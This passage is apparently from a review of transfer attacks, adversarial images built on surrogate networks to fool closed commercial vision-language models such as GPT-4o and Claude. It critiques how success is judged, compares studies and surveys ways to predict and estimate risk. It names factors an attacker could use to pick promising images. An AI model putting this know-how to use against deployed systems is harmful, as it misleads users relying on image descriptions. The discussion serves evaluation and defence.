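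A description can be partly right, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge in two ways whether an attack had succeeded. In the keyword method, people wrote several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o checked whether these words or similar ones occurred in the description. In the rating method, the model under test described both the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.3 counted as success. GPT-4o was instructed to give ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 only to descriptions that share a general theme but are not highly similar.

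Suppose a model describes the altered picture as "a child at a party". The description contains one of the three keywords, which is enough under the loosest keyword rule but not under a rule that requires half of them. A judge might rate it 0.4, which counts as a success if the threshold is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5.

The same M-Attack pictures got these results:

| Model | At least one keyword | At least half | All keywords | Rating above 0.3 |
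|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 54% | 13% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 75% | 53% | 11% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% | 3% | 29% |

For GPT-4o, the success rate of over 90% claimed in the paper's subtitle holds only under the rating. Under the strictest keyword rule, the rate is 13%. That rule is probably too strict, since a person describing the target picture might not use all the keywords either, and the fair figure lies somewhere in between.

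The loosest keyword rule counts some chance matches as successes, because everyday words such as "man" or "street" will appear in some descriptions whatever the attacker does. Under this rule, an older attack, AttackVLM, scored 8% on GPT-4o whether the budget was 4, 8 or 16. A real effect should grow with the budget, so most of this 8% is probably coincidence. Sending the unaltered pictures and scoring the answers against the same targets would directly measure the rate of chance matches.

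Li and colleagues also ran a larger test on 1,000 pictures and varied the threshold of the rating. The table compares M-Attack with AnyAttack, an earlier method:

| Threshold | GPT-4o: AnyAttack | GPT-4o: M-Attack | Claude 3.5: AnyAttack | Claude 3.5: M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.9% | 86.8% | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 61.4% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 39.9% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

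On GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeds about twice as often as AnyAttack at a threshold of 0.3 and about 22 times as often at 0.7. On Claude 3.5, which attack succeeds more often depends on the threshold. The rates also fall unevenly as the threshold rises. AnyAttack's rate on GPT-4o falls to 8.2% at a threshold of 0.4, so a third of its pictures must have been rated about 0.3 to 0.4. The usual threshold is 0.3, at the bottom of this range, so a slight change in how the judge rates pictures would turn hundreds of successes into failures.

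The number of pictures also matters. With 100 pictures and a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack beat AnyAttack on Claude 3.5 by 29% to 23%, but with 1,000 pictures it lost by 19.4% to 21.1%. In the smaller test, Li and colleagues also used a setting that did well on Claude 3.5. With the setting they used for the other models, M-Attack's rate under the loosest keyword rule was 24% instead of 31%. An attacker who could not query Claude would not have known which setting to choose.

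An attack with a low score can still stop the model from describing the picture correctly. When AnyAttack missed its target, the answer was vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 76% of cases on Gemini 2.0 and 13% on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Someone who relies on the descriptions would count many of these as successful non-targeted attacks, but neither method of judging records them.

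### Comparing studies and models

Published attack success rates for commercial models are hard to reproduce. For M-Attack on GPT-4o, Li and colleagues report 95% on 100 pictures and 86.8% on 1,000, while *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) gives 73%. The pictures, the threshold or the version of GPT-4o may have differed. The later paper's own attack scored 37.0% on Claude 3.5 under the loosest keyword rule, but between 12% and 17% in another of its tests, which apparently used a model's rating.

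Even the ranking of models by resistance to attack varies between studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the most resistant of the three models that Li and colleagues compared, but it was the most vulnerable in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), with a targeted success rate of 80%, compared with 64% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4o. The two studies used different attacks and different matching rules. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* counts an answer as a success if it names both the original object and the target. This rule favours the attacker, because a model that reports a dog with a faint truck pattern over it may have described the altered picture quite accurately. GPT-4 recognised 10% of the pictures as attacks, and GPT-4o recognised 24%.

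Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They sent 1,000 pictures to 15 models from seven companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They kept GPT-4o as the judge but raised the threshold for success from 0.3 to 0.5. The higher threshold is a better definition of success because it requires the same subject and not just the same theme, but it means that their rates cannot be compared with the earlier ones. Their attack beat M-Attack-V2, the successor to M-Attack, by 12.3 points on Claude Opus 4.6. The margin over the complete method may be smaller, because they switched off one component of M-Attack-V2 to give every method a single target picture.

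Asking a yes-or-no question is one way to avoid needing a judge. *On Success and Simplicity: A Second Look at Transferable Vision-Language Attack Pipeline* (2026) alters a picture and its caption together and asks the model whether they match. Two small models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series resisted the attack better than their GPT-4.1 counterparts. The answers are easy to count, but a model that always answered "no" would presumably appear to fail every time. "No" may also be correct if the altered caption no longer fits the picture.

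Despite their faults, these studies show that the danger extends beyond public test models. M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 61.4% of 1,000 pictures even at the stricter threshold of 0.5, although it had built them without access to the model's parameters or answers. Coincidence cannot plausibly explain that rate. It is unknown why Claude 3.5 resisted the same pictures. Anthropic may have used a defence, or OpenAI's model may have more in common with the surrogates, but the companies do not publish enough about their models to settle the question.

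### Predicting transfer

Mao and colleagues found three factors that may help a tester predict whether a particular picture will fool a particular service. Attacks succeeded more often when the overall change was large, when the surrogate was confident in the wrong label, and when the original picture was already hard for the surrogate to classify.

Across the four services, attack success rose almost in proportion to the surrogate's confidence when this was measured as the lead in probability of its top label over the next, but had no clear relation to the lead in raw scores. The two measures respond differently to the scale of the scores. Suppose a surrogate gives two labels raw scores of 4 and 2, a lead of 2 in raw scores and 0.76 in probability. If all the network's scores were doubled, it would choose the same labels, but the raw lead would double to 4 while the lead in probability would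 rise only to 0.96.

The finding about hard pictures is weaker evidence of transfer, because the surrogate and the service may mislabel the same pictures even without an attack. An attacker can use all three signs to choose the more promising pictures from a large collection, but not to predict whether a particular picture will work.

In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) ask how an organisation could estimate its overall risk, rather than the risk from a single picture. They argue that complete testing is infeasible because it would require finding every region of altered pictures that fools both the organisation's model and some possible surrogate. That conclusion is reasonable given the number of possible pictures and surrogates, but one of their supporting arguments is flawed because it relies on a proof that a different problem, fitting a simple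 classifier to data with outliers, is computationally hard.

They propose testing with a few surrogates chosen for how much they resemble the model. The measure of resemblance is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. One feeds the same pictures to both networks and records, for each network, which pictures produce similar internal responses. CKA compares the two patterns and gives a score between 0 and 1. The tester then forms two groups of surrogates S for the model M:

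similar: CKA(S, M) ≥ r₁

dissimilar: CKA(S, M) ≤ r₂, with 0 < r₂ < r₁ < 1

Cox and Bunzel suggest about 0.55 for r₁ and 0.35 for r₂, because most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 when compared with each other. They want at least one surrogate from each group and at least three in total, preferably five or more. The tester attacks the surrogates to produce adversarial images, tries these on the model being tested, and uses regression on the results to estimate the risk.

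Using both similar and dissimilar surrogates is a sensible precaution against testing the same weakness five times. But Cox and Bunzel report no experiments and do not specify the regression, so the accuracy of the estimates is unknown. Mao and colleagues' results on pretraining also give some reason to doubt that one similarity score can predict the success of both targeted and non-targeted attacks. Computing CKA requires the model's internal responses, so the owner of a service can use the method but an outside tester cannot.

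The estimate also depends on what proportion of attackers have a surrogate similar to the model, which cannot be determined by testing the model. If pictures built on similar surrogates succeed 40% of the time and pictures built on dissimilar ones succeed 4% of the time, the risk is 22% when half the attackers have a similar surrogate, but 7.6% when only one in ten does.
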